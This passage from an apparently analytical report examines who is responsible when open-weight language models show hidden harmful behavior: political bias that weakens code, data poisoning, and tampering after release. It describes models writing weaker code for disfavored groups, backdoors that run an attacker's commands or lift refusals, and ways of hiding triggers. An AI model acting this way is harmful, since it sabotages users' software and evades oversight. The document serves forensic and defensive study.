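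The models in the study were small or old, and most did simpler jobs than today's coding agents. The study is therefore better evidence that natural triggers exist than of how strong they would be in a model like Qwen3-Coder.

### Weaker code for Beijing's opponents

The most important real cases concern Chinese models that write worse code when a prompt mentions something politically sensitive. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, running it from the downloaded weights so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could interfere. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the tasks, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 responses that a person had also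 graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or eight percentage points. Each description had 250 responses, so the Tibet prompt produced 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 expected at the ordinary rate. Among 121 descriptions, a few gaps that large could appear by chance. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and chance is unlikely to explain effects for three of Beijing's most sensitive subjects.

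When CrowdStrike requested a web app for a Uyghur community center, R1 built one with working pages but no login check, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. Its apps for a football fan club had flaws too, but much less severe ones. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a complete plan.

CrowdStrike thought the most likely explanation was a side effect of training, but stressed that it lacked the information to be sure. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values," and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad and then behaved worse in general when they appeared in a prompt, which would be a form of emergent misalignment. The refusals suggest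 a simpler explanation, that a model that has learned to avoid helping with a subject might do poor work when it does help.

CrowdStrike found a similar bias, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. So the bias can probably pass from one model to another through distillation. A company that distilled R1 without knowing about the bias could accidentally produce a model that writes weaker code for Uyghurs.

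In an October 2026 experiment on Qwen3-Coder, Hirundo went further than CrowdStrike by trying to remove the cause of the weaker code. The company used unlearning, which changes a model's weights to suppress a chosen behavior, to remove the model's political alignment. The gaps between customers disappeared, and Luria reports that the altered model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks.

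CrowdStrike's explanation predicts roughly this result. If political training weakened the code, undoing it should make the code safer for the affected customers. But the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from sabotage. A developer that had planted weaker code for Beijing's opponents would probably have relied on the same political associations, so the procedure might have erased the planted behavior too. The procedure might also have made the model less sensitive to any description of a customer. Hirundo could test this last possibility by using its method to remove an unrelated behavior and checking whether the gaps remain.

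The samples are also small. If half of the apps in each comparison group were hackable, the 19% gap between the US and Chinese contractors would mean about 18 extra hackable apps out of 190. When the prompt also asked for secure code, Hirundo could break into apps for the US contractor 27% more often than those for a neutral customer, which would mean about nine extra out of 70 under the same assumption. Chance could produce or hide a gap of that size. Luria also says that the consulting firm Booz Allen found a 130% increase in vulnerable code from Qwen3-Coder when the customer was the US government. Hirundo used a stricter measure, counting only flaws that a working attack could exploit, and the customers were different. Even so, the two firms' figures are too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

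Hirundo sells the removal, so it benefits if customers believe that political alignment causes insecure code. Its account also makes earlier work sound more sinister than it was. Luria describes CrowdStrike's results as "early evidence of backdoors," although CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. Luria also says that CrowdStrike couldn't show where the behavior was located, but CrowdStrike had tested the bare weights for that reason. Hirundo's contribution is the removal experiment, which would be much stronger evidence if a group with nothing to sell repeated it.

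### Who is responsible for a side effect?

If CrowdStrike is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not the weaker code. The weaker code would then be a training artifact, but unlike OpenAI's goblins, it would result from a deliberate effort to influence how the model treats certain people and subjects.

Political bias can arise by accident. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that wants a balanced model for editing news but collects slanted articles by mistake. Hostile answers about Joe Biden made up at most 100 of the 5,000 training examples, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias. But a Chinese developer can't easily claim such an accident, because Chinese law requires it to control the political content of its models.

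The legal requirement is a partial defense, because it leaves a company in China little choice about the political training. But it doesn't require insecure code or prevent a developer from checking for it. It may not even require the developer to give foreign customers the same weights. If Hirundo's altered model works as advertised, a version without the political alignment is technically feasible, though a Chinese company might face political consequences for publishing one.

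Whether the developer could have foreseen the harm matters more. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is avoidable. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, they could have stopped early with at least 90% of the intended skill learned and no misalignment. But they knew what to test for, and a developer that has never heard of the problem wouldn't think to check whether a model writes worse code for Tibetans. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Betley and colleagues had published, so it would be harsh to blame the company for missing this.

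Developers now have a much weaker defense if they say they could not have foreseen such behavior. CrowdStrike warned in November 2025 that any model trained to hold particular ideological values could have similar biases. A developer that trained a model on political subjects knows which ones it covered, so it doesn't have to guess the triggers. CrowdStrike found the weaker code with 50 programming tasks and no access to the training data, and a company that can afford to train a large model can afford the same test. Failing to run it on a model released today would be negligent, even if nobody wanted the code to be weaker.

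The hardest case is a developer that runs the test, sees the gap and releases the model anyway, perhaps because the people affected aren't customers it cares about. It would not have planted the behavior, but calling the behavior an accident would be misleading. An outsider can't tell this developer from one that never ran the test, because the weights are the same in both cases. Internal test results and messages would show the difference, but a customer will almost never see them.

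### What an accident looks like

Accidental behavior tends to be a matter of degree. Most of the programs R1 wrote for a customer in Tibet were fine, and some it wrote for ordinary requests were not. The triggers are usually loose, so a model that associates something bad with fish may also react to boats. The effects also spread to related subjects and take several forms. R1's code got worse for Uyghurs and Falun Gong as well as for Tibet, and the failures included missing logins, badly stored passwords and outright refusals. In the political cases, this pattern fits a model that has become generally worse around certain subjects better than it fits a plan to break into particular systems.

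The Hitler persona was an exception, appearing almost every time the researchers repeated their training instruction. Accidents can also be specific. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 was more likely to pretend to run a particular Python program when a math problem contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. One set of its training problems had paired LaTeX with this behavior. A precise trigger can therefore produce a precise response without anyone intending it, if the training data happens to contain the same pattern. But Tülu 3's habit was of no use to anybody, since it only made the model get more answers wrong.

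Accident is a poor explanation when the behavior is exact and useful to someone. Suppose a coding model writes normal software until the prompt contains one meaningless string of characters, and then adds a hidden account with the same password to every program. Similar strings have no effect, and the rest of the code is as good as ever. A general tendency to write careless code on some subject wouldn't produce the same password every time. The model would almost certainly have needed training examples that paired that string with that account, which ordinary data wouldn't normally contain. Someone would have had to write those examples, though not necessarily the developer.

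## Could an outsider have planted the behavior through the training data?

A developer whose model adds a hidden account to every program it writes can still blame third-party poisoning, in which someone outside the company corrupts the training data. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoning the data from attacks in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. An outsider normally controls neither the procedure nor the rest of the data, so this excuse works only for behavior that someone could cause by adding text.

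### How cheap it is to corrupt a dataset

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get corrupted examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this to ten large image datasets. Such a dataset is often a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures themselves. But domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve different pictures from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries, and earlier attacks had often needed no more than that share.

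The researchers found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which most language models learn from. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but Wikipedia copies its articles for outside users on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before an article is copied would stay in the copy even after volunteers corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They recommended that each dataset include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let users check whether a file has changed since the dataset's maintainers first saw it. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this check.

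*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could get text into training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. Without posting on live sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the published filters behind a real training dataset. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and the filters discarded most of those, so text aimed at a random page would reach the final dataset about 0.13% of the time. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Other companies' crawlers and filters would give different rates. The researchers also ruled out online advertisements, because their text doesn't appear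 in the crawler's copy of the page.

### The 250-document result

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grew. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to backdoor models of every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

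The payload was gibberish. The model continued with random words when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, without fine-tuning the model for a task.

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest payloads to teach. Any words will do after the trigger phrase, so the model needs only one simple rule for every subject. A model that sabotages code has to write a working program, recognize which security check matters in it, and leave that check out without breaking the rest. Nobody knows how many poisoned documents it would take to teach this. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoored code, and that earlier work found such behavior harder to achieve than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise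 in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same objection about a backdoor that steals data.

Souly and colleagues tried two other payloads in smaller experiments. They taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, the language switch gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The researchers also didn't test whether any backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model receives.

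The experiments were also small by commercial standards. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, while the first Apertus models trained on nearly 60 times as many. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. We therefore can't assume that 250 is also the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise Qwen or DeepSeek.

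### A backdoor that survived later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Up to 0.1% of the text was poison that associated a trigger with the command. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, using only clean data.

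One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic," which an Anthropic employee might type during normal work. At the highest poisoning rate, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts with such a path. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The other trigger was a string of odd characters that someone would have to place where the agent would read it. It worked for only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

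These rates are higher than the success rate of a single attempt, because the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A model could score 92.7% on this measure while producing the command in only about 8% of single attempts. An 8% rate would still be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

The later training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks and did about as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a customer who ran only such tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

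But the attack needed far more than 250 documents. The researchers report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the data, so the 0.1% rate is about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, an attacker posting in comment sections would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents, the odd-character trigger worked for 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at such low rates.

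The payload was also a fixed command that the model could memorize. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that poisoning can teach an agent to insert subtle weaknesses suited to each program it edits. Their experiment makes it believable that an outsider planted a hidden account that always has the same password, but it gives much less support to a developer that blames an outsider for the varied flaws CrowdStrike and Hirundo found in code written by Chinese models.

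Mild biases may not survive later fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favor one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, their largest model chose the favored brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was 2.6 points. Larger models generally lost more of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger with size. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning includes many examples of answering questions fairly but none of refusing the backdoor's command. A developer that blames outsiders for a general slant should be able to explain why its own later training didn't weaken the slant.

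### Web text that changed real models

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency. The program sent his wallet's private key to a scam website, and within 30 minutes he had lost about $2,500. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that the scammers had spread instructions for using their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites popular with programmers.

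That incident alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT had learned the address in training, so the researchers looked for the same behavior in other models. They collected known scam sites, had AI models write ordinary programming requests related to the sites' contents, and gave the requests to four models without search tools. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then took 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious addresses and tried them on seven newer models. All seven wrote malicious addresses, at rates from 12.9% to 47.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek's V3.1 were among the worst. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because the researchers designed the requests around scams and kept the ones that had produced malicious addresses.

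This is the best available evidence that text written by strangers can make commercial models do harm. The scammers may not have been trying to influence AI models, since the same pages would also fool human programmers. Either way, the developers of these models didn't plant the addresses.

Governments also write a lot of the text used to train models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open training dataset for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked official sites would still collect most of the material. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers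 in Chinese became more favorable to China's government nearly 80% of the time.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. The study's companion website reports that in 75.3% of comparisons, human raters found models' answers about Chinese politics more favorable in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones. Other countries are also sources of this influence, which may be greatest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

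Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but believe it has so far been unintentional. A Chinese developer could use their findings to argue that its model's political slant came from the web. It could even try to explain the weaker code this way, because CrowdStrike suggested that a model's negative associations with a subject might make its code worse. But Waight and colleagues measured opinions, not code. If the web text were responsible, American models trained on the same pages should also write weaker code for Tibetans.

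Strange behavior can also come from a page that nobody wrote to mislead anyone. Several AI models repeat the meaningless scientific term "vegetative electron microscopy." Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* reports that the term may have originated when software read across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacteria as if they were one. Researchers writing for ADM+S, an Australian research center, say that filtering out the phrase would also remove legitimate discussions of the mistake. An investigator who traces a behavior to a web page still has to find out whether anyone meant to cause it.

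### When the poison comes from another model

A developer that uses distillation also trains its model on text from someone else's. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model that favored owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the lists came to favor owls too. But the effect depended on the two models starting from the same base model. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost nothing carried over. Subliminal learning alone would therefore be a poor excuse for a Chinese company accused of distilling an American model.

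Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got past that limit by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. Then they deleted every answer in which a word filter or an AI judge detected the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. But GPT-4.1 still acquired the preference when the researchers trained it on such answers. The effect varied greatly between models. A preference for Ronald Reagan appeared in 96% of the test answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 6% of those from Gemma 4, compared with none from models trained on clean data.

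The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In one, they told an AI filter exactly how the attack worked and what the subject was. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. They also transferred preferences that appeared only after a password. Testing the finished models sometimes exposed the attack, though less often when there was a password.

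Phantom Transfer depends on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in most of the experiments every answer was poisoned. An outsider who slipped in a few hundred answers would probably have no effect. But a developer that distills another model may take a large share of its fine-tuning data from that model, and the effect is strongest when the poisoned share is large. The experiments transferred likes and dislikes, and nobody has shown that sabotage passes as easily through answers that look clean.

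A developer could therefore claim that the company whose model it copied had tampered with the answers. That company would have a possible motive. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic is working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful to companies that copy them. But that is very different from planting a backdoor in a competitor's product, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

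The claim would also be damaging for a Chinese developer, because the developer would have to admit to distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's article recommends export restrictions on those three companies, followed by sanctions if they don't stop. The restrictions would require only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," and a company that publicly blamed distillation for its model's behavior would supply some of those facts.

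The developer could avoid this by naming an open-weight model whose license permits distillation. But investigators could then download that model and look for the same behavior.

### Why inspecting the data may not settle it

If a developer hands over its training data and an investigator finds a suspicious batch of examples, the investigator can train a fresh model on that batch to see whether it misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the fresh model may behave normally even when the batch caused the original model's misbehavior.

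Researchers told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained on them never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Longer training on the Michael lists alone didn't produce this result, and training on 20 times as many Michael lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

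Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples work by providing a contrast. If every list of numbers comes from Michael, the hidden trait could go with either Michael or writing lists, and the model tends to associate it with the lists. Once the training data also includes lists from other users without the trait, only Michael's name separates the lists that have it from those that don't. The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to happen, and unrelated examples didn't create the backdoor on their own.

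The effect can also occur when a model isn't learning from another model's answers. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 600 examples of outdated bird names, again for Michael, and it adopted a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%.

An investigator would therefore need the whole mixture, or at least everything in it that resembles the suspicious batch. She would then have to train models on several combinations of the data, which is affordable with 100,000 short examples but not with trillions of tokens. Even a successful experiment would not settle who was to blame. If a stranger wrote the poisoned examples and the developer innocently added the clean ones that activated them, neither would have caused the behavior alone. The stranger may not have known that the poisoned examples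 would work.

### Checking the excuse

A developer that blames an outsider is claiming that particular text got into its training data. It should usually be possible to find that text, whereas an accident may leave nothing recognizably suspicious. If a model always writes the same password or web address, the developer can search its data for it, and *OLMoTrace* shows that searching billions of documents is practical. Outsiders can search too, because Common Crawl regularly publishes copies of the web, and a poisoned page may remain in an old copy after its author deletes it. Failing to find the text in these copies proves little, since the developer may have used other sources and, as Banerjee and Aarne's examples show, the responsible text needn't contain the trigger or the payload.

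Finding the page doesn't clear the developer either, because one of its employees could have posted it. The investigator would need to know who controlled the page and whether it appeared early enough for the developer to collect it before training. A page with a long history and an author who has cheated other people would be much better evidence that an outsider planted the behavior than a page that appeared shortly before training and nobody else had reason to read.

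Any company that crawls the public web can collect the same text, so other models should often show similar effects. Chen, Saba and colleagues found the scam addresses in all 11 models they tested, from both American and Chinese developers. If only one company's model misbehaves, the excuse is weaker but still possible. Other companies' filters may have removed the page, and Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the same poison could have an effect in one mixture of data and none in another.

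An outsider would also need a motive. The scammers in the cryptocurrency case had an obvious one, because they received the money. It's harder to find an outsider with a motive that would explain Hirundo's results with Qwen3-Coder. The Chinese state is the most obvious party outside Alibaba that would want its opponents to get weaker code. Blaming the government might clear Alibaba's engineers, but it would do little to reassure an American customer. Someone who wanted to discredit Alibaba would also have a motive, but would probably have chosen something easier to notice.

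The outsider explanation is even weaker for the upload that Cohere recorded, because a thief would have gained nothing from a test string sent to a bucket that apparently didn't exist.

Even if people accept that an outsider planted the behavior, the developer may still have been negligent, because it chose to train on text it hadn't checked. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have done. Hashes have been known since 2023 as an easy protection against altered files. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the rest of a page, and Chen, Saba and colleagues recommend checking the addresses in generated code against lists of known scams. A developer that took none of these steps would have a poor defense if its model sent customers to a scam site.

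Holding the developer to the same standard would be unfair if the attack was Phantom Transfer, which no known filter reliably stops, or a few thousand documents of plausible prose hidden among billions. In those cases it is more reasonable to expect the developer to test the finished model thoroughly and tell customers where its data came from.

Most companies would much rather admit to negligence than to sabotage. A developer whose training data was poisoned by an outsider therefore has a strong reason to search that data and publish any planted pages it finds. If a developer blames an outsider but never identifies a planted page or lets anyone else look for one, investigators should give the claim little weight.

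## Could someone who modified the model after release be responsible?

A developer may claim that someone altered the model after release. Unlike blaming poisoned web pages, this denies that the hidden behavior is in the developer's own model. It is the easiest excuse to check, but it will often sound plausible at first because many people who use an open-weight model have never run the official weights.

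### How a model reaches its users

The developer usually uploads the weights to its own page on Hugging Face along with several smaller files. One of these is the chat template, a short program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the format the model was trained on. Some models also come with code that runs on the user's computer.

Large models are awkward to run in this form because of their size. At 16 bits per parameter, the 176 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take up about 350 gigabytes. Other people therefore publish compressed versions that store each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, the same model would take up about 90 gigabytes. Others publish fine-tuned versions, or adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behavior without replacing its weights.

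Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune, but that figure may include copies on other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that 180 to 210 new derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of the year. In an undated table on Hugging Face that counts 134,553 derivatives, about 70% were adapters, 21% were fine-tuned models and 7% were compressed versions.

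More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that individuals uploaded most of these models, that some have millions of downloads, and that the weights of every one differ from the original's. They ask how a user could tell if someone had also added a backdoor. Nobody could inspect all these models, and a difference from the official weights is not a sign of malice, because removing refusals changes the weights too.

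### What someone in between can add

In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an early open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the altered model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which is unsurprising because the test didn't cover history. They uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI," without the "h." According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI but didn't mention that the model had been altered.

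Altering a model has since become quick and cheap. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes how, in early 2025, a programmer took a weekend to train a coding model to put backdoors into some of the code it wrote. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked two Anthropic models to plant backdoors in small models that read images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that tampered model files can also make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

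The most relevant demonstration used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that Cohere later made accusations about. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered it to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a meaningless string of characters. They changed only 0.019% of the parameters, all in a component that looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens and feeds them into the main computation. They made two altered versions, one for each set of test requests. With the string, these versions gave harmful answers to 47.8% of requests in one set and 64.0% in the other. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. Alibaba's original model gave harmful answers to at most 3.5% of requests in either set, with or without the string.

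One altered version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so a customer would be unlikely to notice the change. But the payload would mainly help someone who wanted forbidden answers from another company's chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show that such a small edit could make a model sabotage its users' code. The Datatech Times' headline, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), could also lead readers to think that Pillar Security had found a backdoor in a published model, when its researchers had made one themselves.

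Someone can put a backdoor in a model's chat template instead of its weights, without access to the model's training or to the computers that run it. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, and Pillar Security says they tested 18 models from seven families.

### Comparing the files

An investigator should start by saving every file that was in use when the behavior appeared, including the template, any adapters and any code. She can then compare each file's hash with that of the official file. If everything matches, nobody altered the model between the developer's page and the accuser's computer. If only the weights match, the template or the code may be responsible.

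Checking only part of a model can miss an alteration. The BadEngram alteration left most of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next unchanged, including the large table of stored values that the altered component reads from. Fogel and colleagues built a program that compares every file with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, identifying exactly the six blocks of parameters they had changed.

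Unlike a hash, a signature identifies who published the files. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard in which one signature covers the weights and all the accompanying files.

But a signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model. A developer that planted a backdoor could still sign the model. Maruseac and colleagues list information about training data as a future addition to the standard. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model only if the infrastructure that trained it is trustworthy, which is what's in dispute when a customer suspects the developer.

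Signing is still useful to an investigator, because a developer can't easily disown a file that it signed. It also protects an honest developer against look-alikes such as PoisonGPT. A developer that expects to blame someone else's modifications has a reason not to sign, so regulators and large customers should require signing.

Compressed copies are harder to check because their hashes never match the official ones. An investigator can compress the official weights again and see whether the result is identical, but only by repeating the original process exactly. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. None included all the information needed to do this. All of them lacked details of the software build used, which can affect rounding and therefore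 the values in the file.

This is mostly due to poor record-keeping. In a trial on eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one from the information on the model's page. After they supplied two settings that the page had left out, they reproduced seven. All four repositories belonged to one uploader who documents his work unusually well, so files from an average repository would probably be harder to reproduce. A signature from the uploader wouldn't solve the problem because, as Liu and Tsai point out, someone who backdoors a model while compressing it can still validly sign the result.

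### Running the official weights

Comparing files shows whether a copy differs from the original, but not whether the difference caused the behavior. To find that out, the investigator has to run the same prompts on the official weights. She should start with the developer's own template and no compression, adapters or added instructions.

The number of runs an investigator needs depends on how common the behavior is. If a derivative misbehaves in 20% of runs and the official weights behave normally in all of 100, she can be 95% confident that the official weights misbehave in less than about 3% of runs, which is enough to blame the derivative for most of the problem. But 100 runs would be far too few to test for something as rare as the upload that Cohere recorded.

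A test with plain settings can also miss a hidden behavior. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that ran a command on the user's machine when the computer had an Apple chip, but did nothing unusual with the same weights on an Nvidia chip. The backdoor depended on slight differences in how the chips round numbers. An investigator who tested the official weights only in an Nvidia data center would wrongly clear the developer, so she should also test them on the kind of machine where the behavior first appeared.

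If the official weights behave normally, she can swap in the suspicious copy's components one at a time, starting with the template, until the behavior returns. Adapters, the most common kind of Qwen derivative, are particularly easy to test because she can remove them.

If an investigator reproduces the behavior in the official weights, the developer can't blame a later modification and has to claim an accident or poisoning before release. If the behavior occurs only in a derivative, the developer is normally not responsible for it, but could still be responsible for other behaviors. A behavior can also occur in both at different rates. If the official weights write insecure code in 5% of runs and a compressed copy does so in 30%, the developer is still responsible for the 5%.

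The person who modified the model may also be innocent. Microsoft noted in February 2026 that harmless failures in modifying a model, as well as malicious changes, could produce behavior resembling a backdoor.

Blaming a later modification is a weak defense against Hirundo's and CrowdStrike's findings, because both companies tested the developers' own weights. Alibaba could have suggested that Cohere had tested an altered copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, especially since the BadEngram experiment had been in the news less than two weeks earlier. It apparently never did, perhaps because Cohere could have answered by publishing a few hashes.

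A developer might keep the official weights clean and publish a backdoored derivative under a false name. The check would then wrongly clear the developer. The backdoor would reach only the people who chose that copy, but there might be many of them, since anonymous uploads can become very popular. An investigator would have to find out who controlled the account, and the weights would give little help with that.

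### Hijacked accounts and replaced files

The hash check works only if the files on the developer's page came from the developer. Hugging Face lets only an organization's administrators upload under its name, which is why Huynh and Hardouin had to upload under a misspelled name. If someone stole an administrator's password and replaced the real files, anyone comparing hashes would wrongly conclude that the replacements came from the developer.

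A signature would expose the swap if the developer kept its signing key separate from the account. It wouldn't help if the intruder also had access to the signing system, or had altered the model before the developer signed it. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't detect either case.

Still, a claim of hijacking is much easier to test than a claim of poisoned data. If the hijacking happened, the developer should have an internal copy that differs from the public one, and customers who downloaded the model before the intrusion should have copies that match the internal one. Hugging Face, which has no obvious reason to protect the developer, may have records of who logged in and from where. A developer that really had been hijacked would also want to warn its customers quickly. If it mentions the intrusion only after someone finds a backdoor, and offers no records, investigators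 should be skeptical. Even with good records, they might not be able to tell an intruder from an employee who used a valid password.

The developer could also replace a file after an accusation, so that skeptics who download the model find nothing wrong. This is risky with a popular model because thousands of people may still have the old version. One old copy with a different hash proves little, since its owner could have altered it, but matching copies from several people who don't know each other would be hard for the developer to explain. Signing the model would strengthen this evidence. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log that records each time a publisher signs a model. If the old copy matches an entry in the log, the developer can't plausibly deny having published it.

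### Behavior that appears only after modification

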